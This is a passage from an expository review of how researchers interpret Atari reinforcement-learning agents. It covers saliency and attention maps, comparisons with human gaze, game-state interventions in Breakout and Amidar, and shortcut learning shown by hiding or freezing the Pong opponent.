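Here r_between is the average rank of pairs from different designs, r_within is the average rank of pairs from the same design, and M is the number of pairs. R is 1 if every pair from different designs differs more than every pair from the same design, and about 0 if the design makes no difference. R was 0.97. The reported p-value of 0.01 is the lowest possible with 99 random reshufflings of the labels.

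R compares whole profiles, which include the paddles and the displayed scores as well as the balls, so a value near 1 does not mean the balls alone account for the difference. Beylier and colleagues had already noticed in 2024 that Dual agents gave more attention to the displayed scores than the other agents.

### Which ball do the agents hit?

To test behaviour, Beylier and colleagues gave 20 agents from each design 100 trials. In each trial, both balls reached the agent's side at the same time but more than a paddle's length apart, so the agent could hit only one. The agents mostly hit the ball with the higher score in their profiles. The Distractor agents also hit ball 2 in some trials, which fits the attention they still gave it.

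This test measures a preference between two targets. An agent that follows both balls but chooses ball 1 because it is worth more would hit ball 1 in all 100 trials, and so would an agent that has no information about ball 2. A mixed result, such as 70 hits on ball 1 and 30 on ball 2, is also ambiguous. The agent may compare the balls' positions in every trial, or it may follow whichever ball first attracts its response and lose track of the other. Evidence of simultaneous tracking would require ball 2's position to influence the agent's movements while it plays ball 1, which a count of hits doesn't measure.

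The reward design also influences both the attention profile and the choice of ball. The two can therefore agree across designs even if, among agents trained on the same design, those that attend more to ball 2 don't hit it more often.

Beylier and colleagues report that swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences. The appendix they cite describes 20 newly trained agents per design. Their attention profiles kept the same pattern, but the appendix does not include their choices of ball. The swap also changed the agents' input only slightly, because they receive a greyscale picture in which the usual conversion gives the white and yellow balls brightness values of 236 and about 226 out of 255.

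An agent may therefore tell the balls apart mainly by other means. The opponent's paddle follows ball 1, so an agent could identify ball 1 as the one level with that paddle. If an agent sometimes confuses the balls, that would be another reason why the Distractor agents hit ball 2.

In a further experiment in the 2024 version, Beylier and colleagues repeated the 100 trials for 50 Dual agents with all 861 combinations of displayed scores. The displayed scores changed which ball the agents hit, but the effect differed greatly between agents, even though they were trained on the same design. One group favoured ball 1 until its own displayed score approached 40, near the end of the game at 41, and then turned to ball 2. Another group changed its preference when the opponent's displayed score passed 10. An average over the 50 agents would have hidden both patterns. These agents can evidently play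 either ball, so their networks must have usable information about each at some time, though perhaps only about one at a time.

The 2024 version also measures how often a single neuron depends on several objects together. A neuron counts towards a set of objects if its relevance for each of them exceeds a quarter of its highest score and it has no relevance for any other object. In all three designs, most such neurons depended on the balls alone, or on the balls and one of the paddles.

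This measure seems closer to measuring simultaneous tracking, but it can give both false positives and false negatives. A neuron that adds the heights of the two balls depends on both but, like an average of two ghosts' positions, does not keep them separate. A network with separate neurons for each ball could track both without any neuron counting towards the pair.

### Recoloured bricks in Breakout

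Beylier and colleagues also trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. DQN and its variant QR-DQN learn to predict the future reward from each action, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. The profiles differed between algorithms in every game, with R between 0.80 and 0.93.

In Breakout, all the agents first shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle. DQN and QR-DQN later returned to the bricks, which ended up with about 60 per cent of their attention, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO agents.

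The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (reward with new colours − normal reward) / normal reward

An agent that drops from 400 points to 20 has a Δr of −0.95. DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1, while A2C and PPO agents stayed around 0. As a control, Beylier and colleagues recoloured a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had no measurable effect on any of the four. The weakness would not have been visible in normal scores, since QR-DQN reached about 400 points, as A2C and PPO did.

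They suspected the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN learn repeatedly. When they increased its size from 100 to a million stored steps, attention to the bricks rose from about 25 to about 60 per cent. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, though the effect was weaker in QR-DQN. The experiment had only three agents for each buffer size, but it is more informative about causes than a comparison of algorithms, because the researchers changed one factor and both the attention profile and the behaviour changed.

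The Breakout result is the best evidence that the profile reflects something the agents depend on. Changing a heavily highlighted object ruined their play, while changing a comparable area elsewhere did not. But the recolouring affected all the bricks at once, and the profile treats them as a single object, so the result does not show how many bricks an agent tells apart. The new colours may also have disrupted the network's response to the ball near the bricks.

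### Comparisons with human gaze

Other researchers have scored maps by how closely they match where people look. Two studies use Atari-HEAD, a collection of eye-tracking recordings from people who played Atari games slowly enough to look at each frame.

*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* compares several algorithms but concentrates on PPO agents in six games. Agents get into situations that skilled people avoid, so the researchers trained a network on human gaze recordings to predict where a person would look in any frame. For 100 frames per game, they correlated these predictions with the agents' saliency maps, made by local blurring. The average correlation was 0.17 for untrained agents and 0.32 for trained ones. More than half of the final resemblance was thus present before training, perhaps because conspicuous shapes affect both people and untrained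 networks. PPO agents trained from different random seeds resembled one another far more closely, with a correlation of 0.92.

During training, the agents' attention maps became more like human gaze as game scores rose. But just before PPO agents lost a life in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, their maps were more human-like than usual. In one such frame, both the agent's map and the predicted human map mark Ms. Pac-Man and a nearby ghost, and the agent then runs into the ghost. The researchers interpret this as correct attention followed by a wrong decision. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps became less human-like before a loss, and the agents often did not attend to enemies that a person would have looked at.

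*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) tested maps from attention modules inside the agent. Its "sparse" design adds such a module to the standard Atari network. Its "dense" design uses smaller, more closely spaced windows to get sharper maps, but then sums the features across all positions, which loses information about where they were. The paper scores each map by rescaling it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaging its values at the points where people looked, so a map unrelated to gaze would score about 0.

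| Game | Game score, sparse | Game score, dense | Match with gaze, sparse | Match with gaze, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 624 | 532 | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| Enduro | 5,094 | 2,114 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,421 | 4,977 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
| Seaquest | 2,440 | 1,368 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Space Invaders | 9,359 | 1,549 | 1.66 | −0.23 |

The sparse agents played better in all five games, but the dense agents' maps matched human gaze more closely in Breakout and Seaquest. Nikulin and colleagues compared five designs and found that none was clearly best. They describe all five as better than random, although two of the dense design's results are below 0, with a wide spread. On another measure, which corrects for people's habit of looking at the centre of the screen, the sparse design scored 0.45 in Seaquest, below the chance level of 0.5.

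The behaviour of one sparse Seaquest agent is more informative than these averages. When the first few pixels of a target appeared at the left edge, the agent's attention map immediately highlighted them, and the agent turned and shot the target. It ignored targets in the top part of the screen, and its attention did not follow them as they moved. The map marked only some targets and the agent shot only those, so the map is at least consistent with the agent's behaviour.

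An attention map's resemblance to human gaze is weak evidence of how an agent decides, partly because a map can resemble gaze without responding to the game at all. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to select the places on the screen that best predict a player's next action. On a scale where 1 is random, the places selected from agents' play matched predicted human gaze with a score of 3.25, and those selected from human play scored 3.75. A plain blob in the centre of the screen scored 2.92. In Enduro, the blob scored 5.05, while the places selected from human play scored 3.36.

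The places where people look may also be insufficient for an agent. Krauss and Yairi trained agents that could use only 16 per cent of the picture. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an agent that sees everything, the agents averaged 0.52 when given the parts chosen by predicted gaze and 1.10 when given the parts that best predicted human actions. Gaze doesn't capture what people remember or see in the corner of the eye, so an agent restricted to the gazed-at regions lacks that information.

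When people track several targets, their gaze can even rest where there is no target. *Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking* (Hyönä, Li and Oksama, 2019) reviews experiments in which people follow some of a set of identical moving dots. When participants in one experiment successfully followed three dots out of eight, their gaze was closest to the centre of the three targets 65.7 per cent of the time and closest to each target only 8.5 per cent. Studies that counted only gaze within a set distance found less looking at the centre, about 4 to 34 per cent. If agents are scored on how closely their attention maps match human gaze, an agent whose map marked the empty centre could score higher than one whose map marked all three targets.

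### Labels, averages and saliency methods

The researcher has to choose in advance what counts as an object, and this choice limits what a profile can reveal. Beylier and colleagues list the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man as one object, and likewise the aliens in Space Invaders. An agent that followed only the red ghost could therefore have the same profile as one that followed all four. Empty corridors get no score, even if they matter to the agent's route. Since all the listed objects must be present, the Ms. Pac-Man inputs come only from moments with a fruit on the screen.

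Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can miss relations such as distances and velocities. If an agent acts on the gap between ball and paddle, the profile divides the relevance between the two objects and does not show that the agent combined them. They also tested faulty labels in a simulated driving task. With a few large objects, leaving one out changed the profile most, while with many small parts, mislabelling them distorted it more.

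Even with a separate label for each ghost, the averages would not show whether an agent switches its attention between objects. An agent that gives half its attention to each of two balls in all 50 inputs has the same profile as one that gives all its attention to ball 1 in 25 inputs and to ball 2 in the other 25. Publishing the shares for each input would distinguish these two cases, but the 50 inputs are isolated moments, so they could not show how an agent's attention moves from one decision to the next.

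In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that sees only one region of the screen at a time, chosen from 25 positions, and remembers its last four views. Early in games, its overall map of where it looked resembled the human one. However, it looked at things in a different order from humans and regularly missed approaching enemies. They conclude that saliency maps alone are not enough to evaluate how an agent samples the screen. Their agent's summed map can cover several objects even though the agent never looks at more than one region at once.

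A profile also depends on the saliency method used to produce it. Beylier and colleagues therefore repeated their main analyses with gradients, SmoothGrad and local blurring. The preferred ball in each two-ball design stayed the same, though the difference between the balls was clearest with relevance propagation. Every method also showed the DQN and QR-DQN agents' emphasis on the bricks, but SmoothGrad exaggerated the bricks' share in A2C and PPO agents. In Pong, the three alternatives assigned more saliency to the agent's displayed score than relevance propagation did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the alternatives' blurrier maps let saliency spill over from the paddle when it is close to the top wall.

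One less robust result came from a task where a simulated arm presses coloured buttons. Agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons more attention than agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009). Gradients differed in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

These checks make it unlikely that the ball preferences or the emphasis on bricks are artefacts of relevance propagation. They are weaker evidence about what the agents use to choose actions, because Beylier and colleagues adapted the three alternative methods to measure changes in the last hidden layer instead of the output. In A2C and PPO agents, that layer feeds both the policy and the value estimate, so a high score may reflect an effect on the value estimate alone.

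## Testing what a map suggests by changing the game state

Beylier and colleagues tested a suggestion from their profiles by changing the game, recolouring the bricks in Breakout. Atrey and colleagues found that researchers seldom run such tests. In a set of 90 papers, 11 used saliency or attention maps as evidence for claims about an agent. Those papers made 46 such claims, only three of which had any further experimental support.

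### What the 46 claims assert

All 46 claims treat a highlighted area as what the agent focuses on, and 40 also use it to explain the agent's behaviour.

| Type of map | Claims | Explain behaviour | Tested further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Hiding objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |

*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018) makes seventeen of the gradient claims, some of them about several ghosts at once in Ms. Pac-Man. In one frame, the agent's gaze "locks in on three vulnerable ghosts". In another, the agent "detects all ghosts" but has no way out because they are closing in from every side.

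These pictures are weaker evidence than they look. The agent of Yang and colleagues has a built-in module that, in these games, produces two sets of importance ratings for the places on a 7 by 7 grid. To draw a gaze, the researchers take the highest rating in a set and mark the pixels that would change it most. With their layer sizes, each rating depends on a 36 by 36 pixel area of an 84 by 84 picture. Three nearby ghosts can fit inside that area, so all three can be marked because of one rating. The marks also don't show what affects the agent's choice of action, since they are based only on the rating.

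The claim about the trapped Ms. Pac-Man is hard to refute because it allows for her being caught, which would normally be evidence against an agent keeping track of ghosts. Atrey and colleagues give a similar example from Seaquest, where the agent shot at a diver and the researchers explained that it had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. It is unclear what observation could show that explanation to be wrong.

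The three claims that were tested all describe something an agent does badly. One group suspected that its Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised routes, so it added a pellet next to a familiar route, and the agent went past it. The same group turned a formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left, without success. Another group thought its Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, and found in further games that it mostly died of suffocation. None of the claims that an agent follows something useful were tested this way.

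The survey took five of its attention claims from Mott and colleagues and four from Nikulin and colleagues, and it lists all nine as untested. This is slightly harsh, because Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into Seaquest, which is relevant to their claim that the agent attends to enemies. The survey omits the 2019 claim by Manchin and colleagues, whose Grad-CAM pictures fit none of its four types.

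### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues describe an agent and its game as a causal loop. The game keeps a hidden state, which includes the position of every object, and draws the screen from it. The network turns the screen into logits, the agent chooses an action, and the action changes the state. Saliency methods that alter the input change the screen after the game has drawn it, whereas Atrey and colleagues change the state itself.

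They distinguish three kinds of change by whether the change affects the state and the concepts that a claim is about. The examples here apply their scheme to the junction with a ghost on each side.

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Blur the pink ghost |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Mirror the whole scene, leaving one ghost on each side |
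| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes | Move Ms. Pac-Man away from the pink ghost, which also changes her distance from the red one |

In research on causality, a "fat-hand" change is one that unintentionally affects other relevant things. A test of tracking needs a change that deliberately alters one relevant thing and leaves the rest alone, such as moving only the pink ghost, but the scheme has no separate category for this.

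Editing the state of the original games is difficult because their source code is not available. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018, *ToyBox*) therefore began rewriting Atari games so that researchers can pause a game, edit its state and resume play. By 2019, the collection contained Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019, *Toybox*). To check the copies, Tosch and colleagues trained thirty agents on each version of each game, and the agents performed about as well in the copies as in the originals. The collection has no Ms. Pac-Man, so the five enemies in Amidar are the nearest substitute for that game's ghosts.

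### A claim that a test could refute

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in the form "{X} is salient, which implies that the agent has learned {R}, resulting in {B}". X is a set of concepts such as "bricks", R is something the network represents, and B is behaviour. These three parts correspond to what the map highlights, what the network encodes and what the agent uses. The first three rows of the table are their hypotheses, and the last puts the claim "the agent tracks all the ghosts" into the same form.

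| Claim | What is salient (X) | What the agent has learned (R) | What it does (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout tunnel | The bricks | To identify a partly complete tunnel | Moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel |
| Amidar score | The displayed score | To use the score as a guide | Follows similar paths from game to game |
| Amidar enemies | An enemy | To identify enemies close to the player | Avoids collisions |
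| Ms. Pac-Man ghosts | Each of the four ghosts | A separate, updated position for each ghost | Becomes less likely to enter a corridor when any one dangerous ghost enters it, wherever the other three are |

The ghost claim can now be tested. If moving the pink ghost into a corridor that the agent was about to take doesn't change the agent's policy, the claim is false for that ghost. A map might also highlight all four ghosts if the agent registers only the nearest one. But this rival claim predicts that moving a more distant ghost would have no effect, as long as it stayed farther away than the nearest one.

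A claim can follow the template and still be too vague to be useful. For example, "avoids collisions" is also true of an agent that has memorised a safe route.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

For their case studies, Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Amidar with A2C for 40 million iterations, using the standard convolutional network without memory. They made one kind of map from gradients, another by blurring local areas of the image, and a third by hiding whole objects.

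In one Breakout frame, the map strongly highlights a gap in the wall of bricks. Players can send the ball through such a tunnel to the space above the wall, where it removes many bricks quickly. Researchers had often described agents as aiming for the tunnel, and Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if this were true, the highlight should move with it. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency at the tunnel weakened as it moved left and strengthened as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and they mirrored the scene with and without the ball and paddle. The saliency around the mirrored tunnel did not match the original in either case.

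They expected the saliency to stay nearly the same because a trained network's weights do not change. But even with fixed weights, an object can matter more in some situations than in others. When the ball is heading for the right-hand wall, even an ideal player might be able to use a tunnel on the right but not one on the left. So if only the bricks move, the saliency may change even if the agent does aim at tunnels.

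Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks is fairer because it preserves the distances between them. A true mirror image would also require reversing the ball's horizontal direction and mirroring the earlier frames in the stack, and the paper mentions neither. Even with a true mirror image, an agent that always opened its tunnels on the right might have learned to use only those. The result is good evidence against a general skill of aiming at tunnels wherever they are, but it doesn't rule out a habit of aiming at tunnels on one side.

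A behavioural test by Foley and colleagues is more direct because it measured where the ball went, without using a map. They took two agents trained with PPO and removed all but one brick from a column, so that a single hit would complete a tunnel. They repeated this for every brick on the board, with thirty trials each. Both agents kept sending the ball to their usual places whatever the layout. The agent trained for 10 million steps usually sent it to the right-hand side, and the one trained for 50 million usually sent it to the centre column.

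Changing the game state can also support a claim about tracking. Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball at 72 angles, and the agent handled most of them, including some it may never have seen in training. It scored nothing when the ball travelled horizontally, because such a ball never reaches the bricks or the paddle. An agent replaying a fixed sequence of moves could not have handled so many angles, so this agent evidently responds to the ball's position or direction.

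### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player earns points by covering every line segment of a grid while five enemies patrol it. The maps often highlight the displayed score as strongly as the player. Since the game always unfolds the same way, the agent could be using the score to look up its next move.

Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
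- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The results are averages over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps. All four alterations changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern over time. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so even the highest accounts for only about 7.5 per cent of the variation.

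The paper's main text reports only one of the four correlations as significant, but its appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three. Neither count means much, because neighbouring time steps are not independent measurements. The researchers also set the saliency to zero after a death and kept the last reward for the remaining steps, which alone can produce a correlation between the two.

If an agent looks up its moves from the score, we would expect its play to change with the score while the saliency stays the same, so this result does not refute the map. Suppose the agent goes left when the score is 20 and right when it is 30, and has no preference when the score is hidden. Saliency here is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits when the score is hidden, so it can be the same at both scores even though the moves differ.

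| Displayed score | Logit for left | Logit for right | Saliency of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 30 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hidden | 2 | 2 | – |

The agent makes opposite moves at the two scores, yet hiding the score has an equally large effect both times. Similar saliency therefore does not imply similar behaviour. The experiment still supports the basic meaning of the highlight, which is that the agent's output depends on the score, because changing the score changed the agent's play.

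Atrey and colleagues' narrower conclusion is that saliency leaves behaviour "underdetermined". Their final conclusion, that saliency maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships", fits this case less well, because the map had picked out something that affected the agent. It is less certain that the agent used the score as a guide, because a score of 3,000 or a constantly changing number may simply have disrupted the network. Changing a similar number of pixels elsewhere on the screen would have helped rule this out.

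### Moving the enemies in Amidar

The third case study is the most relevant to tracking because it measures five moving enemies separately. Watching the maps gave Atrey and colleagues the impression that enemies near the player were more salient. This would make sense if the agent avoids enemies, since a distant enemy rarely affects the next move.

The researchers first recorded 1,000 frames of a game and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured the saliency again. If closer enemies are more salient, the correlations between distance and saliency should be negative.

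| Enemy | Hiding: as recorded | Hiding: after moving enemies | Blurring: as recorded | Blurring: after moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

With the object-hiding method, only enemy 4 clearly shows the expected pattern in the recorded game. The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because the paper gives it a p-value of 0.35, and a correlation that large over 1,000 frames would be highly significant. When the researchers moved the enemies, all five correlations were close to zero.

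The blurring results support the original impression more than the paper suggests. It reports no correlation for this method, but in the recorded game all five enemies were more salient when they were closer, and all five results are highly significant. After the researchers moved the enemies, the pattern remained only for enemy 1, with a p-value of 0.01. Other changes during the game may explain the difference. Tosch and colleagues note that the enemies start far from the player and close in as the game goes on, so anything else that changes over that time could also alter the saliency. Moving an enemy at a given moment changes its distance without those other changes.

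The near-zero results after the moves are not very precise. For the hiding method, the printed correlations and p-values imply only about 110 to 150 measurements for each of enemies 2 to 5, so the researchers would probably have missed a true correlation of −0.15. For the gradient method, the appendix gives zero for every slope, correlation and p-value after the moves. An ordinary regression cannot produce that combination, so these figures cannot show whether a correlation exists.

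Another difficulty is how Amidar's enemies move. Tosch and colleagues concluded that they follow fixed loops, probably stored as a table of positions. In a copy of the game that works this way, an enemy moved by a researcher jumps back to its scheduled place at the next step. If Atrey and colleagues used such enemies, each change to an enemy's position lasted only one step. If they left the earlier frames in the stack unchanged, the agent's input also showed an enemy jumping across the board.

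Even a precise null result would be about saliency, not the agent's actions. An enemy to the left and an enemy to the right can be equally salient but have opposite effects on which way the agent moves, as with the scores of 20 and 30. Atrey and colleagues did not report how the action probabilities changed when they moved an enemy. Their result removes a reason to think the agent watches nearby enemies, but it doesn't show that the agent ignores them.

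Stronger evidence comes from changing how the enemies move in Amidar. Tosch and colleagues gave a trained agent enemies that turned at random or chased the player on sight. At first the agent did surprisingly well, even when the enemies started close by, because it used the jump button to get past them. Without jumps, it died quickly under every movement rule except the fixed schedule from training. Tosch and colleagues conclude that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid them.

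In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that DQN agents also relied on familiar game states. In one example, they marked a single line segment as already covered at the start. This left the agent closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth. When they covered a few segments or started the player somewhere new, the agent often stood still.

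If enemies follow a schedule, an agent can avoid all five without tracking any of them. It only needs to know how far the game has progressed, which it could learn from the displayed score. This would explain both why the score is bright on the saliency map and why saliency is only weakly linked to distance, although Atrey and colleagues did not test the two together. Amidar with scheduled enemies is therefore a good game for showing that an agent can appear to track enemies when it doesn't. A researcher who wanted to find out whether an agent can track several enemies would need to train it with enemies it can't predict from the schedule.

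### How far the results reach

Three case studies cannot show how many of the 46 claims are wrong, especially since Atrey and colleagues chose their hypotheses by watching for unusual, interesting or popular behaviour. They tested one kind of agent, without memory, on two deterministic games. Even agents trained in the same way can react differently to an altered game. *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examined this variation across eight training algorithms and three Atari games.

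The case studies also included no agent with an attention module. This is a large gap because *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 32 works on saliency maps, 15 of them based on attention. Atrey and colleagues expect parts of their method to carry over to recurrent agents, but warn that repeated changes would work badly because such agents remember earlier ones.

The paper seems to have received no direct reply, and later researchers mostly cite it as a warning. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) write that the earlier paper showed that popular explanations of Atari agents are often unfalsifiable and do not hold up, which is more than three case studies can establish. They argue that saliency maps of trained networks lack a ground truth, since nobody knows independently how the network reaches its decisions. They therefore rebuilt the Atari console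 so that gradients can pass through it. The copy reproduces the memory and screen exactly in all 64 games they tested. A researcher can apply a gradient method to this console and compare the result with the console's known workings. Failure would be a reason to distrust the method, though success would not prove that it works on a trained agent.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) tested whether objects marked on its maps affect the agent's action by erasing marked cars from frames of Enduro. In one frame, erasing a car changed the action from accelerating to accelerating while moving right. This supports the claim that the marked car influenced the decision, which saliency measurements in Amidar could not show. But erasing pixels counts as a distortion in Atrey and colleagues' scheme, because the car remains in the game's state. The examples also cover only marked cars, so they do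 not show whether erasing an unmarked car would have changed the action too.

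## Hiding or freezing one object: the Pong opponent and other altered games

The Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues won almost every game, yet its saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. This may be because the agent inferred the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues hid the opponent from other Pong agents and found evidence of this shortcut (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024).

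### An opponent that gives away the ball's height

A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 20 million frames, using the standard convolutional network and a four-frame stack. These agents averaged 16.4, compared with −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a human tester. Importance maps for the PPO agents and for DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as if the agents followed all three.

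The researchers then made the opponent invisible. It went on playing, and the ball looked and moved as before, so everything a player needs to return the ball was still on the screen. The agents' scores fell to about the level of random play.

The explanation is that the opponent follows the ball with a small delay, moving down when the ball is below its paddle and up when the ball is above. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every tenth frame. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two heights was 0.996, where 1 is perfect, and two rank correlations were 0.995 and 0.964.

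The opponent's height predicts the ball's height accurately enough to play by. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels that the agent's paddle can cover, its standard deviation is 156/√12, or 45 pixels. Knowing the opponent's height reduces the standard deviation to √(1 − 0.996²) = 0.089 of that, or about 4 pixels, which is small compared with the agent's 16-pixel paddle. An agent that copied the opponent's height would therefore hit most balls without any information about the ball itself. The opponent also keeps following the ball while it travels towards the agent, which is when the agent needs to know the ball's height.

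The maps correctly marked the opponent, since the agents needed it, but they didn't show how the agents used it. A viewer would naturally assume that a good player watches the opponent to send the ball past it.

### Decisions that a person can read

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the shortcut in a different kind of agent, which they call a Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent, or SCoBot. In a concept bottleneck, all the information for a decision passes through a layer of quantities people can understand, such as an object's position.

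A SCoBot first receives a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as their current and previous positions. In these experiments, the list came from the console's memory. The agent then computes relations from a fixed set, which includes the distance between two objects and an object's speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers. Finally, an algorithm called VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate the network, so a person can follow each decision as a series of comparisons.

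In the paper's Pong example, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles. This is more specific than a bright mark on the opponent because it shows the quantity and the comparison used. But the example covers only one game state, and the tree might use information about the ball in others. It is also evidence about SCoBots, not the pixel agents. Delfosse and colleagues infer that the pixel agents use the same shortcut because their performance collapsed similarly when the opponent disappeared.

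It is less clear why an agent would rely on the opponent rather than the ball. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers, which makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue. That could explain why pixel agents rely on the paddle, but perhaps not why SCoBots do, since they read positions from memory.

SCoBots are easy to repair, because a researcher can delete a quantity and train the agent again. In the experiment, the researchers removed the opponent from the object list, along with several properties and relations they considered unnecessary, although the paper first describes deleting the distance between the player and the opponent. The retrained agents scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots with nothing removed.

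These agents also played well when the opponent was invisible, which was inevitable because they received the same information in both versions. Their normal score is more informative because it shows that an agent can win at Pong using only the ball and its own paddle, so the original agents did not need the shortcut.

A second fix left the opponent in place and changed the reward. Delfosse and colleagues gave a SCoBot extra reward for keeping its paddle near the ball's height, mainly to speed up learning. An untrained agent needs about 2,230 steps on average to win its first point, but with the extra reward it needed about 820. They also report that the resulting agents did not rely on the opponent.

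### Changing a game through its memory

The invisible opponent is one of many alterations that the same research group has collected. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games, which they made by changing the numbers a running game stores in the console's memory.

Hiding or freezing one object requires knowing which memory values the game acts on. In Pong, two memory cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect, and the game overwrites the new value at the next step.

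Delfosse and colleagues used this to build a version of Pong called Lazy Enemy. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, the program resets the opponent to the height where it last hit the ball. After the agent returns the ball, the opponent moves normally again. The opponent stays visible throughout, but the agent can no longer use its height to predict where the ball will arrive.

PPO agents trained on normal Pong scored 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against a frozen opponent. Agents trained against the frozen opponent from the start scored 18.1 against it, so the altered game is no harder to learn and the standard network can play it well.

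In the larger HackAtari study of 2025, Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of pixel agent and several kinds that receive objects as input. The collection had by then grown to more than 200 game variations, and they tested 32 of them, spread over 17 games. (The paper also gives this number as 30, but its list contains 32.) Each agent played 30 games per version, and the scores are averages of the middle half of the results.

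The table shows the pixel agents' scores in Pong. The last column gives the change on a scale where −100 per cent means a fall to the level of random play, about −20.6 in both versions. MDQN, C51 and i-DQN are variants of DQN, and IMPALA learns from many copies of the game at once.

| Player | Normal Pong | Frozen opponent | Change relative to random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
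| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Five of the six agents depended heavily on a moving opponent. IMPALA did not, although it also learned from pixels and could have used the same shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its smoother updates and way of collecting experience may help, but they did not test this. The paper is inconsistent about whether its PPO agents used the same type of network as IMPALA, so the network's role is uncertain.

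The five agents that failed still did better than random play. A score of −15 means the agent won about 6 points to the opponent's 21. These agents may have returned some balls because the frozen paddle happened to be at the right height, or because the ball had some influence on them.

### What the human players add

Blüml and colleagues argue that a fall in score is most revealing when the altered game is no harder than the original. To check whether the altered games were harder, they recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and one variation for another 15.

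According to the paper's appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. The main text gives the number of participants as 134, which the appendix does not explain. With 128 people, the average was between eight and nine per game.

People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. The exceptions were Bank Heist, where scores dropped slightly, and Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Most agents did much worse, and even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

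| Change to the game | PPO, before and after | IMPALA, before and after | People, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout: ball and paddle turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
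| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

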